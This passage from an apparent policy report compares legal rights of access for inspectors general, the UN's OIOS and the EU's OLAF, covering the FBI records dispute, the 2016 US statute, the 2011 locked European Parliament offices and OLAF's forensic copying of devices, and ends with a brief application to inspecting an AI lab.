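The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advises the executive branch on the law, and agencies normally treat its opinions as binding. In May 2014, the deputy attorney general asked the office whether the department could lawfully give the inspector general the three kinds of record. The department had made a similar request in 2011 and then withdrawn it. The office answered almost fourteen months later, in *Access of Department of Justice Inspector General to Certain Information* (2015).

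The lawyers started with the secrecy laws, because there would be no conflict if those laws already permitted disclosure to the inspector general. The laws largely did permit it.

Title III allows one "investigative or law enforcement officer" to share wiretap contents with another when appropriate to the official duties of either. The inspector general's staff count as investigative officers. Horowitz's office argued that everyone in the department has an official duty to cooperate with it, so any request should qualify. The lawyers disagreed, citing their 2000 opinion that "official duties" means duties related to law enforcement. Under that reading, the inspector general could obtain wiretap contents to investigate possible crimes by employees or to review how the department prevents, investigates or prosecutes crime. A routine financial audit, or a review of record-keeping or the department's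 civil lawsuits, probably wouldn't qualify.

One exception in Rule 6(e) lets an "attorney for the government" receive grand jury material to do that attorney's job. In the late 1990s, the department persuaded two federal judges that the inspector general's attorneys qualified. The Office of Legal Counsel later decided that they didn't. It reasoned that the phrase covers only lawyers who could be assigned to prosecute, and that the Inspector General Act bars the Attorney General from giving an inspector general's staff that kind of operational work.

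As a result, the Office of Professional Responsibility had easier access to grand jury material than the inspector general, even though it was less independent. The office investigates misconduct by the department's lawyers and answers to the department's leadership. It had been getting the material under a 1984 opinion, because in principle its lawyers could be assigned to prosecute.

The inspector general could still get grand jury material through another exception in Rule 6(e), which lets a prosecutor share it with any government staff whose help the prosecutor considers necessary for enforcing criminal law. Since the department's leaders supervise prosecutions, they could use this exception for most reviews of law enforcement. The FBI could share credit records if this might help in approving, conducting or supervising foreign counterintelligence investigations.

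Under the opinion, the inspector general could obtain legally protected records in "most, but not all" of the cases in which the office might request them. The lawyers thought all three reviews that had prompted the original request qualified for access to wiretap material. Senator Charles Grassley complained that 46 of the opinion's 68 pages were about the secrecy laws and only a few about the Inspector General Act (Grassley, 2015). The complaint is a bit unfair, since those 46 pages contain nearly everything the inspector general gained from the opinion.

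### Why "all records" was not enough

In the remaining cases, a secrecy law forbade disclosure and the Inspector General Act required it. The lawyers applied two rules of interpretation to resolve these conflicts.

Two rules of interpretation favor the secrecy law. Under the clear statement rule, where Congress has given special protection to very sensitive information, lawyers and courts should not infer that another law removes it unless Congress made that intention clear. The second rule is that a specific law normally prevails over a general one, whichever came first. The secrecy laws set out exactly who may receive which information and when, while the Inspector General Act just grants access to "all records".

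The lawyers then looked for a clear statement in the Act and didn't find one. The Act didn't mention any of the three secrecy laws or include a general phrase such as "notwithstanding any other law". The word "all" wasn't enough, because the Supreme Court had held that sweeping words like "all" and "any" don't by themselves displace such presumptions. The inspector general had also pointed to another subsection, on requests to other agencies, which refers to existing statutory restrictions. The main access clause has no similar phrase, which might imply that restrictions don't apply there. The lawyers called this inference "plausible" but not clear enough.

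The Senate committee's 1978 report on the original bill also described the right of access as "subject, of course," to other laws, and gave the Privacy Act as an example. A committee report isn't law, but this one makes it hard for the inspector general to argue that Congress plainly intended to override other statutes.

Horowitz's best argument was based on the structure of the Act. When Congress extended the Act to the Justice Department in 1988, it added section 8E, which lets the Attorney General stop an audit or investigation to prevent the disclosure of certain sensitive information, such as details of undercover operations. Congress had therefore considered sensitive material at the department and chosen to protect it through a personal decision by the Attorney General, on listed grounds. Horowitz argued that the general right to records and this one exception formed a complete scheme,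 so FBI lawyers could not add exceptions from other laws.

This is a sensible reading of the Act, but it infers an override from silence, which the clear statement rule is meant to prevent. Perhaps a stronger objection is that the rule fit this situation poorly. Secrecy laws mainly protect witnesses, suspects and people whose phones the government has tapped, but the inspector general wanted the records to check on the officials who did the tapping. The Office of Legal Counsel had itself reasoned similarly in 1984, when it concluded that showing grand jury evidence to the Office of Professional Responsibility would not deter witnesses, because only the prosecutors' conduct was under scrutiny.

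### Whether the department withheld anything

In its statement for an August 2015 Senate hearing, the Department of Justice (2015) wrote that it was "unaware of any occasion" on which the inspector general had sought material in the three categories and not received it. It added that such material was a very small part of what the inspector general requested. Over the previous year, the FBI had handed over nearly 400,000 pages and 136,000 e-mails.

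Horowitz largely agreed with the first point. At the same hearing he testified that his office had eventually received the records in every review where it had met resistance, but often after months of delay and usually after he had personally raised the matter with senior officials. So the two sides disagreed more about whether late access with permission counts as access than about the facts. Some records were still outstanding at the time. The FBI was processing 1,325 e-mail attachments from one old request, and neither side said publicly how many, if any, contained protected material.

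The department and Horowitz also described the effect of the 2015 opinion differently. The department stressed that staff could now hand over wiretap and credit material without approval from the department's leadership, and that the test was objective and concerned the nature of the review. Horowitz replied that someone in the department still had to apply the test. On the day the opinion was published, the inspector general's office had already warned that it would need the department's permission to see important files (DOJ OIG (2015)). Both descriptions are accurate. The opinion removed the need to ask the Attorney General each time, but it also gave the FBI a legal reason to keep screening, because some records were off limits in some reviews.

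The opinion's exclusions were fairly narrow, since few financial audits are likely to need the text of an intercepted phone call. The reasoning was more dangerous because it would apply to any sufficiently specific secrecy law. Horowitz cited preliminary research that had found more than 1,000 laws restricting disclosure.

### Two budget provisions compared

Congress tried to settle the matter before the opinion came out. In December 2014 it attached a rider to the Justice Department's budget for fiscal year 2015, forbidding the department to spend money on denying records to the inspector general. A year later, after the opinion, Congress passed a new rider for fiscal year 2016. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Effect of Appropriations Rider on Access of DOJ Inspector General* (2016) quotes both riders in full.

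| Part of the rider | Section 218, fiscal year 2015 | Section 540, fiscal year 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose access | "the Inspector General of the Department of Justice" | "an Inspector General funded under this Act" |
| Which records | "all records, documents, and other materials in the custody or possession of the Department" | "any records, documents, or other materials available to the department or agency" |
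| What an agency may not spend money on | Denying timely access; preventing or impeding access | The same, "under any provision of law" |
| Exception | "in accordance with an express limitation of section 6(a)" of the Inspector General Act | A provision of law that "expressly refers to the Inspector General and expressly limits" access |
| Duty to provide records | Not stated | Agencies must provide them "in a timely manner" |
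| Secrecy after access | Not stated | The inspector general must follow the legal limits on further disclosure |
| Failures to comply | The inspector general reports them to Congress within five days | The same |

The 2015 rider failed because of its exception. Section 6(a) was the access clause of the Inspector General Act, and it isn't obvious what an "express limitation of section 6(a)" would be. The Office of Legal Counsel found three possible meanings:

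- A limit that appears in section 6(a) or mentions it by number. This is the most natural reading, but it would have cancelled the Attorney General's power under section 8E, which doesn't mention section 6(a). The lawyers thought Congress could not have meant that.
- A limit that is specifically about disclosures to inspectors general. This was Horowitz's reading. Section 8E would survive and the three secrecy laws would not apply.
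- Any law that expressly forbids disclosure and so has the effect of limiting section 6(a). On this reading all three secrecy laws would still apply.

The lawyers considered the last two readings reasonable and chose the one that preserved the secrecy laws, because an ambiguous text can't be a clear statement. They also cited a very strong presumption against reading a budget act as changing permanent law.

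This result fit poorly with the rider's purpose. Congress had passed the rider because the FBI was withholding records, and under the lawyers' reading the FBI could keep withholding them for the same reasons. The rider would then do little more than require promptness and a report when the department failed to comply. But the drafters had left room for this reading, because they neither named the three secrecy laws nor wrote that no other law justified a refusal.

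The 2016 rider dealt directly with conflicts between laws. Changing "all" to "any" made no difference, since the Office of Legal Counsel had already found neither word sufficient. The important additions were "under any provision of law" and a narrower exception. The Office saw only one plausible meaning, that the rider overrode other secrecy laws. The rider's language was close to "notwithstanding any other law", and its single exception would have been mostly pointless if those laws still applied. The exception also clearly covered section 8E, so the rider did not accidentally override any part of the Inspector General Act.

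The rider stopped agencies from using that year's money to withhold records, but it did not amend the secrecy laws. The lawyers reasoned that any refusal would use some of an employee's paid time, or at least some electricity and paper, so the department had no lawful way to refuse. An official who spent money on a refusal might also breach the Anti-Deficiency Act, which has criminal penalties for knowing and willful violations. The lawyers concluded that the department "may (and must)" disregard the three secrecy laws when it gave records to the inspector general, until the fiscal year ended on 30 September 2016.

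The deputy attorney general passed this on to the department's divisions on 2 May 2016. By then the dispute was largely over in practice. The inspector general's office reported that, to its knowledge, nobody had denied it documents or caused excessive delays on legal grounds since December 2015, when Congress passed the rider (DOJ OIG).

### Confidentiality and privilege at smaller agencies

The 2016 rider lasted only one year and covered only agencies funded by the same budget act. Other inspectors general had run into the same problem. In August 2014, 47 of the 72 then in office signed a letter to Congress about restrictions at three agencies, the Justice Department, the Peace Corps and the Chemical Safety Board (federal Inspectors General (2014)). They wrote that in each case the agency's lawyers had read another law, or a rule of legal privilege, as overriding the Inspector General Act.

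The Peace Corps sends American volunteers to work abroad. More than a hundred of them had reported that the agency ignored allegations of sexual assault, blamed the victims or mishandled their cases, and Congress responded in 2011 with the Kate Puzey Act. The act protected the confidentiality of people who reported an assault and gave the agency's inspector general, Kathy Buller, a large role in checking how the Peace Corps handled their reports. In July 2013 the agency's general counsel concluded that the confidentiality rules overrode Buller's right of access, and the Peace Corps began to withhold victims' names and the details of the assaults from her.

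This was a harder case than the FBI's. A volunteer may be less willing to report an assault if more people will read about it. But Buller could hardly check whether victims were getting proper care without knowing what had happened to them. After about two years of argument, two congressional hearings and a hold on the nomination of the agency's director, Buller and the Peace Corps signed an agreement that gave her more of the information, but not all. Buller told Congress in February 2015 that the legal opinion still stood, so the Peace Corps could cancel the agreement at any time.

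Arthur Elkins, the Environmental Protection Agency's inspector general, also oversaw the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents. When he asked the board for documents for an investigation, it refused, citing attorney-client privilege, the rule that keeps a client's communications with a lawyer confidential. In September 2013 Elkins sent the board a formal report of a serious problem. The board forwarded it to Congress, as the law requires, but still withheld the documents. It mostly gave in after the senior Republican and the senior Democrat on the House oversight committee told it to in June 2014.

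Elkins then finished the investigation and found enough evidence to conclude that the board's chairman and two senior officials had broken the law on federal records by using private e-mail for official business. In effect, the privilege claim had allowed an agency to delay an inquiry into its own leaders. The 47 inspectors general suggested a reasonable rule for such cases. Privilege may limit what an inspector general can pass on or publish, but it does not justify withholding the document from the inspector general.

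Commerce Department lawyers advised that showing certain records to the department's inspector general might break another federal law. The refusal was not resolved in time, and the inspector general had to abandon an audit. A council that represents all the federal inspectors general described the case in a letter attached to Horowitz's testimony of August 2015. The same kind of legal argument had a less serious outcome at the Justice Department, where the inspector general had always received the records in the end.

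### The 2016 amendment

Congress made the change permanent in the *Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2016*, which became law on 16 December. The Act added the word "timely" to the old access clause and gave inspectors general access "notwithstanding any other provision of law". Only a law "enacted by Congress" that expressly refers to the inspector general and expressly limits the right of access can still restrict it.

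Under that exception, only Congress can limit an inspector general's access, so an agency's own regulations, policies and non-disclosure agreements don't count. The law must also name the inspector general, which rules out the secrecy laws that the FBI had relied on. Finally, the law must expressly limit access, a condition that would matter at the Peace Corps. The Kate Puzey Act refers to the inspector general because it gave Buller duties, but a general rule that staff must keep victims' details confidential is probably not an express limit on her access.

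The new wording's effect on attorney-client privilege is less certain. Judges developed the privilege, so an agency could argue that it isn't a "provision of law" and still applies. The better reading is that the wording overrides the privilege, because it would be strange if a rule that Congress never enacted could still limit access when most Acts of Congress no longer can. A drafter could avoid the argument by adding "or any privilege".

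The drafters also dealt with the main reason for having secrecy laws. Under a new subsection, nothing in the clause allows an inspector general to publish information that another law protects. The override therefore gives the inspector general access to the agency's records but leaves the old restrictions on public release in place. This makes a broad override easier to accept, because the agency can't object that the law would allow a wiretap transcript to be published in a newspaper.

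Congress used more targeted overrides elsewhere in the same Act. It exempted inspectors general from the special procedures that apply when an agency compares two databases by computer, for instance to find people who claim the same benefit twice. It also exempted their audits and investigations from a law that requires agencies to get clearance before collecting information from the public. Both laws slow the use of records rather than forbid access to them, so an override limited to access might have left them in place.

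The right of access is less secure against future laws, because Congress can't bind its successors. A later secrecy law could cut back an inspector general's access if its wording were clear enough. But the current text requires limits to be express, so a lawyer who claimed that a later law had limited access by implication would have to explain why that requirement didn't apply. Since 2016 the agency has had to show that Congress meant to make an exception, whereas in 2010 the inspector general had to show that Congress had meant to override other laws.

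### The grand jury procedure

In the permanent law, Congress limited access to one of the three categories, grand jury material. The inspectors general covered by the 2016 rider could demand this material like any other record, but most of them now have to request it, and the Attorney General decides whether they get it.

The inspector general sends the request to the head of the agency, who must tell the Attorney General immediately. The Attorney General then has 15 days to decide, and must grant the request unless access would be likely to do one of five things:

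- interfere with a criminal investigation or prosecution that is under way
- interfere with an undercover operation
- reveal the identity of a confidential source, including a protected witness
- pose a serious threat to national security
- significantly impair the trade or economic interests of the United States

The Attorney General informs the agency head of the decision, and the agency head informs the inspector general. If the decision is to refuse, the Attorney General has 30 days to send a statement of the reason to the judiciary, intelligence and government oversight committees in both chambers of Congress, and to any other appropriate committee. The inspector general can send comments to the same committees.

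This is a well-designed way to handle one very sensitive category. The agency under investigation has no say in the decision. The Attorney General must decide within 15 days, can refuse only for listed reasons, and must justify a refusal to people outside the executive branch. Those reasons are still fairly broad, though, especially the last one. The Act also has no rule for what happens if the Attorney General misses the deadline. A default in the inspector general's favour would have fixed that.

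This procedure does not apply to the Justice Department's own inspector general, who has the ordinary right of access to grand jury material. Congress gave no reason in the text, but the obvious one is that the Attorney General heads the Justice Department, so the procedure would have let the head of the agency under oversight decide on its inspector general's access. It would also have restored much of the arrangement that Horowitz had spent years trying to end. The Attorney General still has the power under section 8E to stop an inquiry, and the 2016 Act extended that power to cover access to information.

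### How the UN and EU texts would fare

Neither the UN bulletin nor the EU regulation has wording like "notwithstanding any other provision of law". The two texts would probably fail in different ways if they conflicted with a secrecy law.

OIOS has a right to "all records, documents or other materials", which puts it in roughly the same position as American inspectors general before 2016. Suppose the Secretary-General issued a separate bulletin that made staff medical files confidential and listed the people who may see them, but left out OIOS. A UN lawyer could repeat the American reasoning almost word for word, since the medical bulletin would be more specific and "all" is not a clear statement. The medical bulletin would also be newer, and it would have the same legal rank because the access right is itself only in a Secretary-General's bulletin. OIOS's position would be weaker still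 if the General Assembly had set the confidentiality rule, since the Assembly outranks the Secretary-General.

OIOS could reply that the clear statement rule is an American doctrine, which UN lawyers needn't follow. It could add that under the 1994 bulletin nobody may prohibit it from carrying out any action within its mandate, and that a refusal based on confidentiality comes close to doing so. But the idea that a specific rule prevails over a general one is familiar in most legal systems. The lawyers who gave the first answer would also most likely work for the Secretary-General, just as the Office of Legal Counsel works for the Attorney General.

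The EU regulation has a rule for conflicts, but it restricts OLAF's access. Five listed laws, including those on immunity and data protection, prevail if they genuinely conflict with OLAF's right of access. The list is closed, so an EU agency that relied on its own confidentiality policy should lose, because it would be setting an internal rule against a binding regulation.

Of the laws on the list, data protection would come up most often, because nearly every personnel file, e-mail account and expense claim contains personal data. EU data protection law allows an institution to give such data to OLAF where this is necessary for a task in the public interest that EU law assigns, and investigating fraud is such a task. But a cautious official can question what is "necessary" by asking why OLAF needs a whole mailbox and not just the messages between two people, which leads to much the same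 argument as the one about relevance at Homeland Security. OLAF does have one advantage over Horowitz here. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which is independent of the institutions, oversees how they handle personal data, so the decision doesn't rest finally with management's lawyers.

Immunity affects fewer people, but it can put records beyond OLAF's reach. Under the protocol on the EU's privileges and immunities, members of the European Parliament may not face "any form of inquiry" over opinions expressed or votes cast in their duties. The statute for members adds that documents and electronic records a member has received, written or sent are not Parliament's documents unless the member has formally tabled them. Parliament could therefore refuse a request for a member's e-mails on the grounds that they aren't its records, even in a case about a bribe for a vote, where they may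 be the records OLAF needs most.

Ordinary EU officials have weaker protection. They are immune from legal proceedings for what they do in their official capacity, but the immunity exists only for the EU's benefit, and their institution must waive it unless doing so would harm the EU's interests. The immunity mainly hinders national prosecutors who want to act on OLAF's findings, and would rarely justify withholding a file from OLAF itself.

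## Premises, devices and copies

An oversight office with a right to every record still has to wait for someone to hand the records over, and evidence can disappear in the meantime. Investigators who go to the building can copy a hard disk before anyone wipes it, find papers that nobody listed, and check whether equipment in the accounts exists. But offices and phones hold both private and official material, so people tend to resist a visit more than a request for files.

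### What each text says about entry

Section 406 of the U.S. Code gives inspectors general no general right of entry. Agency heads must provide an inspector general with office space, which gets the inspector general's staff into the building but doesn't entitle them to open anyone else's office. For that they need cooperation or a warrant.

Inspectors general need the Attorney General's authorisation to use warrants, under a separate part of the section that also covers law enforcement powers such as carrying firearms and making arrests. Congress exempted 25 offices, including those in most Cabinet departments, from having to prove they need these powers. Any other office must satisfy the Attorney General that its work suffers significantly without them, that other law enforcement agencies can't fill the gap, and that it has adequate safeguards. The Attorney General can suspend the powers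 if an office no longer meets these conditions or breaks the guidelines, and no court can review that decision. Because the Attorney General also heads the Justice Department, he or she has some control over whether that department's inspector general can search it.

A warrant is no use for a routine inspection because it requires probable cause, and someone checking whether a laboratory follows its own safety rules usually doesn't suspect anyone of breaking the law. The inspector general would have to argue that the authority to make "necessary or desirable" investigations includes inspecting the premises. That is a natural reading, but an agency's lawyer could point out that Congress addressed searches of premises in the same section and set strict conditions on them.

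The UN bulletin is simpler. Its words "assets and premises" let OIOS staff enter a warehouse and count what is in it, or examine a laptop that the organisation owns. The bulletin doesn't mention notice, though the word "unannounced" would have settled whether OIOS must give it. OIOS may work "without any hindrance or need for prior clearance", but clearance means permission, and a manager could argue that OIOS must still give a day's warning. OIOS could reply that a day's warning is a hindrance if it gives people time to tidy up. OIOS probably has the better argument, since paragraph 15 also lets its head order ad hoc inspections whenever the head thinks them appropriate.

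The European Union regulation does contain the word "premises", and it is the only one of the three texts that specifies what investigators may do once inside. They may copy any document or the contents of any data medium that the institution holds and, if necessary, take custody of the originals so that they don't disappear.

### How OLAF inspects an EU institution

The Director-General opens a case and designates staff to carry out the inspection. Since 2020 the regulation has barred the Director-General from personally taking investigative steps. On arrival, the investigators show a written authorisation that lists the powers they may use and the legal basis for them. The Director-General issues this document, so OLAF needs no approval from a judge or the institution.

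The regulation doesn't specify when OLAF must tell the institution about the visit. Since the access is "unannounced", telling someone on arrival should be enough. OLAF must also tell the institution if one of the institution's officials may be a suspect. In exceptional cases the Director-General can postpone this notice by a reasoned decision, which the Supervisory Committee sees only after the investigation closes. If the usual channels wouldn't keep the investigation confidential, OLAF has to use others.

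Most of the evidence is now digital. OLAF's internal guidelines, which Hogan (2021), in *Opinion of Advocate General Hogan*, quoted while advising the EU's Court of Justice on a case, describe the procedure:

1. A digital evidence specialist photographs the devices and the room, and makes an inventory of the devices.
2. The specialist normally copies each device in full. If a preview shows that only part of the data is likely to matter, the specialist may copy just that part.
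3. Each copy is a forensic image, which reproduces the original data bit by bit. It has a hash value, a number calculated from the data that lets anyone check whether the copy is still intact.
4. OLAF's laboratory makes a second copy, the "work file", and runs all its searches on that.

The definitions in the last two steps come from OLAF's *Guidelines Digital Forensic Procedures*. The office takes this care because a court may later need to rely on the data. *25 Years of OLAF*, a retrospective on the office's digital work, describes this kind of copying as one of the most privacy-invasive things OLAF can do. Within the institutions, OLAF can do it whether or not the device's user is present.

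OLAF may take originals away only if there is a danger that they will disappear. Article 4 sets no deadline for returning them and doesn't require OLAF to leave a copy behind. These omissions could be a problem for an institution that needs the files to do its work, but a drafter could easily fix them.

A suspect who thinks OLAF broke the rules can complain to a Controller of procedural guarantees, a post created in 2020. The complaint doesn't pause the investigation. The Controller can only make a recommendation, which the Director-General may reject if they give reasons.

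The procedure depends on someone letting the investigators in. Ligeti (2017) explained to the European Parliament's budgetary control committee, in *The protection of the procedural rights of persons concerned*, that OLAF's investigations are administrative and give it no coercive powers. Its investigators can't force their way past a guard, and in 2011 Parliament's own staff turned them away.

### The offices that Parliament locked

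On Sunday 20 March 2011, The Sunday Times reported that three members of the European Parliament had agreed to propose amendments to draft laws in return for money. Later press reports put the number at four. OLAF opened an investigation at once, partly to stop anyone destroying evidence. On Tuesday 22 March, its investigators went to Parliament's buildings in Brussels and told the authorities there that they intended to inspect the members' offices immediately. OLAF (2011) said in a statement six days later that Parliament's authorities had refused to let the investigators in and had said that Parliament's security staff would secure the offices.

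Parliament's President, Jerzy Buzek, confirmed the refusal in writing on 24 March and asked OLAF to explain why it had the power to investigate. He argued that OLAF could act only where the EU's financial interests were at stake. This was a serious objection, because a bribe from an outsider doesn't take money out of the EU budget.

OLAF answered the next day that the regulation then in force, from 1999, also covered serious breaches of professional duty. An agreement between Parliament, the Council and the Commission extended OLAF's role "beyond the protection of financial interests" and applied it to members of Parliament, and Parliament's Rules of Procedure did the same in detail. OLAF's head, Giovanni Kessler, added that the refusal breached Article 13 of the EU Treaty, which obliges the institutions to cooperate sincerely. EUobserver's *Meer tumult rondom weigering onderzoek antifraudebureau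 naar corruptie Europees Parlement* quotes the letter.

In a 30 March statement that appears in Parlementaire Monitor's *Voorzitter Europees Parlement wil onderzoek Europees anti-fraudebureau met beperkingen toestaan* (2011), Buzek conceded that OLAF could conduct an administrative investigation. But he argued that because the investigation was not a criminal one, OLAF had to respect the members' immunity and could not enter their offices. National authorities could have full access to the offices and computers once Parliament had waived that immunity.

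Buzek did hand over the digital data that the newspaper had sent to one of Parliament's vice-presidents. He kept the offices locked and guarded for the national authorities, and prosecutors in Austria and Slovenia had already written to Parliament about the cases. OLAF was therefore able to investigate but not to search the offices, and the papers and computers in them were left for prosecutors.

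OLAF clearly had the better argument about its mandate, but the immunity question is harder. An immunity that covers opinions and votes doesn't obviously cover taking money for them, and an administrative inspection is not a prosecution. But amendments are central to a member's work, and anyone searching for evidence about them would see a lot of other political material. OLAF's public statement addressed only the mandate, not immunity.

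The 1999 regulation had already given OLAF, an administrative body, unannounced access to the institutions' premises. If, as Buzek reasoned, only criminal investigators may enter a member's office, OLAF cannot use that right there, even though the office is in Parliament's building.

Locking the rooms was better than leaving them open, but a weak substitute for searching them. EUobserver reported that transparency campaigners feared someone would destroy evidence during the standoff. The guards worked for the institution that was refusing entry, and a locked door doesn't stop anyone deleting e-mails from elsewhere. The investigators had also lost the advantage of surprise, because the newspaper had published its story two days before they arrived.

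### Whether anyone has settled the question

Members had tried to get a ruling on office searches well before 2011. Willy Rothley and 70 colleagues went to court because they feared OLAF would not respect their immunity, but they lost their final appeal in 2004. The Court of Justice held that the measure they challenged did not concern them as individuals, according to EUobserver's *MEPs lose appeal over office searches*. The judges therefore didn't decide whether a search of a member's office would be lawful.

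The next chance came when the EU replaced the 1999 regulation. In October 2012 Parliament agreed to keep "immediate and unannounced access" for OLAF, but also to keep the statute that protects members of Parliament (EUobserver's *MEPs to limit anti-fraud investigations*). OLAF would have to inform Parliament before trying to enter a member's office, according to a fuller version of that report (Parlementaire Monitor's *Europarlementariërs scherp op antifraudeonderzoeken*). Ingeborg Gräßle, who negotiated for Parliament, said that OLAF could not intrude on members' rights "on the basis of rumours". The text also called on OLAF and Parliament to agree on an arrangement that respected members' independence.

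The current regulation doesn't contain the words "in advance". Parliament could still claim that, for members' offices, OLAF's duty to inform the institution means informing it beforehand, but that would be hard to reconcile with the word "unannounced".

Parliament returned to the subject in April 2019, when it voted on its position for the amendments that became law in 2020. Its position favoured letting OLAF investigate members' offices, as the title of Agence Europe's *European Parliament supports OLAF investigating MEPs’ offices to protect EU's financial interests* indicates, and a majority defeated an attempt by three political groups to postpone the vote. But the final amendments didn't mention members' offices. The regulation still gives access to "premises" without exception and still leaves the immunity rules intact. If the immunity prevents OLAF from entering members' offices, it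 overrides the right of access, but no rule or judgment has established whether it prevents entry.

In a more recent case, the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which prosecutes crimes against the EU budget, took the European Court of Auditors to court over evidence about the recruitment of one of the auditors' officials. On 10 June 2026 the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, ruled on whether an institution can use unresolved immunity issues and confidentiality rules to block the gathering of evidence (Riehle (2026), in *General Court Rules on EPPO Investigative Powers Vis-à-Vis European Court of Auditors*). The question is close to the one from 2011, but this investigation was criminal, so the ruling does not change Buzek's distinction between criminal and administrative investigations.

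### Inspections at private companies

OLAF also inspects companies that receive EU money. These inspections are legally more complicated because they take place on a member state's territory, but OLAF can call for help if a company refuses to be inspected.

| | Inside an EU institution | At a private company |
|---|---|---|
| Whom OLAF informs | The institution | The member state, in good time; the company, at the latest when the inspection starts |
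| Which law applies | The regulation and the institution's implementing decision | EU law if the company submits; national procedure for any help from national authorities |
| Private devices used for work | Only under conditions that the institution has set | Only under the conditions that apply to national inspectors |
| If someone refuses entry | No procedure | National authorities must help, with a judge's authorisation where national law requires it |

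Resistance includes refusing entry, hiding information and obstructing the inspection. A company has the right not to incriminate itself and may choose someone to assist it, but it can't keep OLAF waiting outside until a lawyer arrives. If the member state doesn't help, the Commission may recover the EU funds under inspection.

In 2018, the General Court considered how much national law applies when nobody resists an OLAF inspection. OLAF had found that Sigma Orionis, a French company, manipulated timesheets and overstated salaries in EU-funded projects. The Commission suspended payments and terminated several of the company's grants. Sigma Orionis objected that OLAF had come without a judge's warrant or a police escort, and that nobody had told the company it had a right under French law to oppose the inspection. A French appeal court had already stopped criminal proceedings against the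 company because it considered some of OLAF's evidence unusable.

*GC Clarifies Relationship between Union and National Law in OLAF External Investigations* (Wahl, 2018) reports that the General Court rejected these arguments. National law matters only when OLAF needs coercion to get in. If the company doesn't oppose the inspection, EU law governs it, and the Director-General's written authorisation is enough. EU law contains no "right to oppose", so OLAF had no duty to tell the company about one. The French court's decision didn't bind the Commission, because only EU courts can declare an act of an EU body invalid.

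The EU legislature wrote much of this into the regulation in 2020. When a company submits to an inspection, OLAF is no longer limited to what national inspectors may see. This is slightly perverse, because a company that cooperates may get less protection than one that makes OLAF call in the police.

The evidence in this case was good enough to end the grants but not to support a prosecution in France. Ligeti had described this problem a year earlier. Each member state's rules decide whether OLAF's reports count as evidence, so national authorities often repeat OLAF's work. An oversight office that expects some cases to end in criminal court would need to collect evidence to that court's standards from the start, even where its own law requires less.

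### How much OLAF may copy

OLAF usually copies a whole device and then looks for what matters. This is hard to reconcile with the rules for companies, which come from a 1996 regulation and let inspectors "copy relevant documents". During a corruption and fraud investigation, Vialto, a Hungarian consultancy working on an EU-funded agricultural project, objected that OLAF was collecting data unrelated to the project.

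Investigators can't tell which of a hundred thousand files are relevant without searching them. Their software has to index the data before it can search by keyword, and OLAF does that indexing on a forensic image. If OLAF could copy only what it already knew to be relevant, the company would have to do the sorting. Homeland Security's auditors made much the same complaint about extracts the department had prepared.

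The General Court found for the Commission in June 2019, and the Court of Justice agreed on this point in October 2021. It held that the right of access to computer data includes making a forensic image from which OLAF later picks out the relevant documents. *CJEU Rules on Guarantees in OLAF's External Investigations (Case Vialto)* (Wahl, 2021) reports that the Court saw the image as only an intermediate step, and not as copying all of a company's data and media. The judges drew an analogy with Nexans France, a competition case they had decided the year before.

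OLAF had offered at the start of the inspection to depart from its normal practice in Vialto's favour. Vialto then refused to cooperate, and the Court held that the company could no longer rely on the offer. This seems fair, and it should make investigators more willing to compromise during an inspection, since a compromise won't bind them if the other side then refuses to cooperate.

Vialto did win on a different point. The Commission had told the national authority running the project that the company had breached its obligations, and had advised excluding it from the contract. The Court held that the Commission should have heard the company first. An earlier hearing by OLAF was no substitute, because OLAF only makes recommendations.

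The judgment is about companies, but OLAF's position inside the institutions is, if anything, stronger. The regulation allows it to copy "any document or the contents of any data medium" that they hold. The word "relevant" doesn't appear in that sentence but does appear in the one on access, so an official could argue that OLAF may read only the relevant part of what it has copied, which is close to what the Court decided for companies. OLAF's investigators were making such copies before the office existed in its present form. *25 Years of OLAF* traces the practice to a case that the EU's courts decided in 1998, about an official called Georges Tzoanos.

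Lawyers' letters may be an exception, because the General Court indicated in a May 2021 order, LG and Others, that legal professional privilege may protect documents from OLAF much as it does in competition cases. An image of a whole laptop will often include such letters, so someone has to separate them before the investigators start reading. If the office does this itself, the client has to trust its staff not to read them.

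Intermediate copies also contain irrelevant data. OLAF keeps investigative data for up to 15 years after it closes or dismisses a case, and the regulation itself doesn't require it to delete the unused part of a forensic image sooner. Ligeti thought the scope and conditions of digital forensics belonged in legislation because the measures are so sensitive for privacy. *25 Years of OLAF* argues that the details belong in guidelines instead, because a law would lock in today's technology and guidelines are easier to update.

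File formats and hash values don't belong in a statute. But OLAF writes its own guidelines, so the people who do the copying also decide most of the limits on it. A statute could set the main limits without tying anyone to a particular technology. It could allow a full copy only for sorting, set a date for deleting the rest, and require someone independent to handle privileged letters.

### Private phones and remote servers

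Officials often use their own phones for work, and those acting improperly have a good reason to. The 2020 amendments let OLAF inspect privately owned devices in the institutions, but only to the extent that people use them for work, and only where OLAF has reasonable grounds to suspect that the contents may be relevant. OLAF must also follow the conditions in the institution's own implementing decision.

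Those conditions are the weak point, because the regulation has no rule for an institution that hasn't written any. An official could argue that OLAF can't inspect a private phone until the institution adopts the conditions. OLAF would reply, probably correctly, that an institution can't cancel a power in an EU regulation by doing nothing, but the messages could disappear before the dispute is settled.

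The requirement that people use the device for work is also hard to apply, because work and private messages share the same apps. The General Court dealt with this problem in a competition case in June 2026. The Commission was investigating whether the French media group Vivendi had started to act on its takeover of another, Lagardère, before it had permission, and demanded messages from staff's personal devices. The demand covered apps such as WhatsApp and Signal if someone had used them for work at least once in three years (Wolters Kluwer, *Personal Communications, BYOD and the Expanding Reach of Competition Investigations*). The court held that such a demand intrudes on private life but that EU law may justify it under certain conditions (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Competition*, 2026).

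The judgment doesn't apply directly to OLAF. The Commission required the companies to produce documents, whereas OLAF's investigators would examine the phone themselves, which is more intrusive. But the Court of Justice used competition law to decide Vialto, so OLAF's lawyers will surely cite this case too.

Some of the data will be off the premises, in cloud storage on an outside company's servers. The regulation has no specific rules for this. *25 Years of OLAF* treats the cloud as one more place where data is stored, and so as open to OLAF, but concedes that the provider has nothing to do with the investigation and that downloading the data takes special tools and enough bandwidth. The wording also leaves some doubt, because OLAF's right covers data "held by" the institutions, and a provider might say that it holds the data itself. But an institution could hardly deny that it holds files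 its staff open every day.

An AI lab would run into this sooner than most organisations, since it may well train its models in data centres owned by someone else. The logs of a large training run could also be too big to copy in full. A bit-by-bit copy of the model would be one more copy that could be stolen, so the safety authority might do better to examine some of the most important material in its original location.

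## Units that claim the clause does not apply to them

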